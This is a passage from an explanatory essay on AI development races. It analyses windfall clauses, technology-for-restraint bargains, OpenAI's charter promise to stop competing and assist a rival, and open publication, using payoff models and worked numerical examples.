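These examples assume equal racers. *Innovation by leaders without winner-take-all* argues that sharing rewards may also change predictions about whether leaders or followers invest more. Those predictions already depend on whether new firms can enter.

### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A developer that signs it promises to give much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Signing costs little in expectation, because any one developer is unlikely to make such profits. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI fairly, but Bova and colleagues showed that the clause could also make a race safer.

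They add it to Armstrong and colleagues' race, in which a safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. The winner now gives away a share t of the prize. The losers receive none of this money, so its value to them depends on how much they like the causes it supports. Let d be the donation enmity, which means that a firm values each unit given away at 1 − d. If no disaster occurs, the payoffs are

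F = 1 − td and S = (1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − d).

The payoff gap is (1 − t)e, so pledging half the prize halves the gap. Dividing the gap by F gives the new effective enmity, e(1 − t)/(1 − td). The leader's safety is its lead divided by this smaller number, up to a maximum of 1.

Bova and colleagues use an example with two firms, an enmity of 0.5, and capabilities between 0 and 2. The table applies their formulas to this example with a donation enmity of 0.3.

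| Share of prize pledged | F | S | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 14% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 3% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.70 |

Both firms gain from the full pledge because it removes a 23 per cent chance of losing everything. They would sign it if donation enmity is below about 0.42. At an enmity of 0.5 they would refuse, since a full pledge would leave each with a payoff of only 0.50.

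Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the chance of disaster without a clause is 45 per cent, and firms accept a full pledge up to a donation enmity of 0.67. At that level, a firm would rather see a rival keep the money than the causes receive it, but still signs because the clause prevents disaster.

Firms can also wait to agree on a clause until they know who is ahead. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 without a clause. With donation enmity at 0.3, a pledge of 68 per cent is just enough for the leader to take every precaution. The leader's expected payoff then doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, even after the donation.

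### Technology in return for restraint

A leader could also give its rival technology instead of money during the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models such a bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

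In the model, two states do AI research. The research produces ordinary advances, which are useful immediately, and occasional accidents, which harm both states. After an unknown number of advances, one state reaches transformative AI. In every later period, that state gains and the other loses.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new advance, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently. The leader becomes certain to arrive first and no longer suffers from the laggard's accidents. Being behind becomes more profitable during the race, because the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research. But the leader keeps the final advance, so the laggard still loses when the leader reaches transformative AI, and the bargain gives the loser nothing afterwards.

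A laggard that is very close would rather try to win than accept this deal. One that is far behind may give up without a deal if ordinary advances are worth little. If those advances are valuable enough, even a distant laggard keeps researching, but the leader has little fear of losing first place to it and may prefer to keep its discoveries to itself. In such cases a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one example, the laggard refuses when it is one advance behind, both sides accept when it is two behind, and the leader refuses when it is three or more behind.

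In the same example, the winner gains 1 in each later period and the loser loses 4. If the loser lost only 1, the two states could not reach a deal at any gap. The laggard would readily give up first place, but the leader would fear losing a race too little to share anything. A higher second-place payoff therefore reduces what a state loses by delaying alone, but it can also prevent a bargain that depends on the leader's fear of losing.

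Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, and the superpowers added a guarantee of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

The treaty does not prove that sharing works because, as the draft acknowledges, alliances also kept countries from building nuclear weapons, and some studies find that civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek them. AI may also be harder than nuclear technology to divide into safe and dangerous parts. Inspectors can tell a power station from a bomb, but in the model every advance the leader shares also brings the laggard closer to transformative AI.

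### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it, and it asked for nothing in return. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

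OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. An organisation that really valued a rival's success this way would have a payoff ratio close to 1. OpenAI's investors would have a lower ratio, because another company's success does not pay them.

If OpenAI kept its promise to stop competing and help the first careful project to get within two years of AGI, that project could delay for safety without losing its place to OpenAI. In Gan's model, reducing the number of laboratories from three to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent. The real benefit could be smaller, because OpenAI's researchers and computing power might speed the project up. The promise also gives careful projects a reason to hurry until one of them gets that close.

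It is unclear whether the promise still guides OpenAI. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, a new statement of the company's principles released in April. He wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before proceeding. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) reported the change under a heading that said OpenAI would no longer step aside. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the new principles.

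But OpenAI never withdrew the charter, which was still on its website after April, and two state governments rely on it. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) to publish the charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI use those principles (Delaware News, 2025).

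In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the company's original plan, treats this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. The statement adds that the promise would be legally binding only if OpenAI put it in its certificate of incorporation, which the company has not done.

OpenAI's leaders have since given a reason not to join a single leading project. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose shared safety standards but also say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

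### Publishing every finding

Gan models an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory immediately publishes each capability finding, so all the laboratories arrive on the same date. With three laboratories, each has a one-third chance of winning the prize however hard it works, though the payoffs for winning and losing don't change.

Publication also corrects how each laboratory weighs the danger. When three laboratories work separately, one that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the hazard it adds. When they share a frontier, its extra research brings the arrival date forward by only a third as much, so its benefit also falls to a third. It then makes the same choice as a single owner of all three would. Its hurdle for delaying another month falls from 8.3 per cent to the discount rate of 0.25 per cent.

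This second effect lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent, from the 12 per cent Gan finds without a speed contest, and lengthens the takeoff period from 55 to 69 months.

The result holds only if publication is complete and immediate, research has no drawback apart from its effect on danger and timing, and the danger is loss of control. The model leaves out the harm that someone might do with a published method.

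Real releases fall well short of these conditions. A laboratory that publishes everything three months late can keep a lead of about three months over its rivals. With the contest sensitivity, κ, at 0.075, that lead raises its chance of the prize from 33 to 38 per cent. A laboratory that does part of its research in private can gain a longer lead. Publishing a model's weights isn't enough either, because the weights don't include the experiments behind the model or the work on its successor. OpenAI predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce how much research it published.

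### Whether anyone can make the winner pay

The windfall clause may be hardest to enforce against the company that wins a race for advanced AI. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with a huge windfall could become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The clause is most credible when the prize is large but courts can still enforce it against the winner, and least credible when the winner gains the kind of dominance that Tan describes.

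Bova and colleagues' example suggests that a firm would often want to withdraw once it learns it is ahead, though they argue that firms that sign early would rarely want to. A leader with a large enough lead would take every precaution even without a clause, so the pledge costs it money and adds no safety. With a full pledge and a donation enmity of 0.3, the leader would be better off without the clause whenever its lead is more than 0.35, which by their formulas happens 68 per cent of the time.

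OpenAI has already undone a similar pledge. Its old structure capped investors' returns and gave any profit above the caps to its nonprofit parent. OpenAI removed the nonprofit's right to that profit in its 2025 restructuring, long before there was any to hand over. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit received a 26 per cent stake worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* calls the change an enormous loss, because the nonprofit might eventually have received trillions of dollars under the caps. Rivals with a contractual right to the money would probably have resisted harder, but a windfall clause pays good causes, so the companies that lose the race might have no right to sue.

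Regular payments during the race can fail for a different reason. Stafford and Trager find that if the leader pays cash to keep the laggard from doing research, the gap between them grows until the laggard can no longer threaten to race and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Cash does work in some of their cases, particularly when advances come slowly. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, though this threat protects the laggard only until the leader reaches transformative AI.

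The threat also requires some knowledge of what the other side is doing. Stafford and Trager test one version in which the laggard can do research in secret and another in which the leader can hide its discoveries. In the second version, the leader hands over one advance at fixed intervals, and the laggard treats a missed delivery as cheating. Deals can hold under some conditions in both versions, but each version hides only one side's actions.

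Under the stop-and-assist promise, the follower has to give something up, and the leader has no obvious way to make it do so. The California agreement applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so Anthropic could not use it to demand OpenAI's help. OpenAI would also have a large say in whether a rival counted as safety-conscious. Open publication involves no payment, but a laboratory can't easily prove that a rival has withheld a finding.

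Companies could exchange shares before anyone wins, so that the loser would already own part of the winner and wouldn't have to rely on the winner's promise. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it would gain something if Anthropic beat it. A share exchange would give less protection against a winner that could ignore its shareholders, and governments can't buy shares in each other.

### Free riders and foreign rivals

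A developer might prefer to let its rivals sign a windfall clause while it keeps its own profits. Bova and colleagues solve this by having the clause take effect only when every developer has signed. A developer that refuses then gains nothing from the others' pledges. But the rule also lets any developer block the agreement. A Chinese laboratory would block it, for example, if its government forbade it to sign.

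Direct payments to losers could also attract extra entrants, as any rise in S might. A windfall clause avoids this because the money goes to good causes. An agreement to share profits would need a fixed list of members, so it would exclude a serious competitor that appeared later.

The nuclear treaty also had free riders. The United States shared nuclear technology with some countries that had not joined, which weakened their reason to do so. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers began to require countries to join non-proliferation agreements before receiving nuclear technology. Sharing AI technology would need a similar condition. Technology sharing is the only one of these proposals designed for rival states, but the leader would have to give a foreign competitor technology that it could use if the deal collapsed.

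Other laboratories would benefit if OpenAI stopped competing, even if they had made no such promise themselves. The charter does not limit the promise to American projects, but the US government would be unlikely to let OpenAI assist a Chinese one.

Open publication allows foreign free riding most directly, because a foreign laboratory could read every published finding, keep its own research private and move ahead of everyone who publishes. Limiting publication to domestic laboratories would help only if those laboratories could keep thousands of people from passing the findings on.

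Even among American companies, an agreement may need the government's permission. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks, and that their worries about antitrust law had made many people suspect other motives. Amodei has asked the government to mediate their cooperation or at least enable it. Gan suggests that authorities distinguish agreements on research pace and safety standards from agreements on prices or output. A plan to share profits would be harder to defend because it resembles a cartel.

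A purely domestic agreement would still reduce the loss from a delay. Suppose two American laboratories and one Chinese laboratory are level, first place is worth 100, and κ is 0.075. If second place is worth nothing, a six-month delay by one American laboratory lowers its expected payoff by 9.2. If an agreement gives each American laboratory a payoff of 60 when the other wins, the loss falls to 6.4, ignoring what the winner gives up to provide this. Including the Chinese laboratory in the agreement would lower the loss to 3.7, so the domestic agreement achieves about half the reduction of the wider one.
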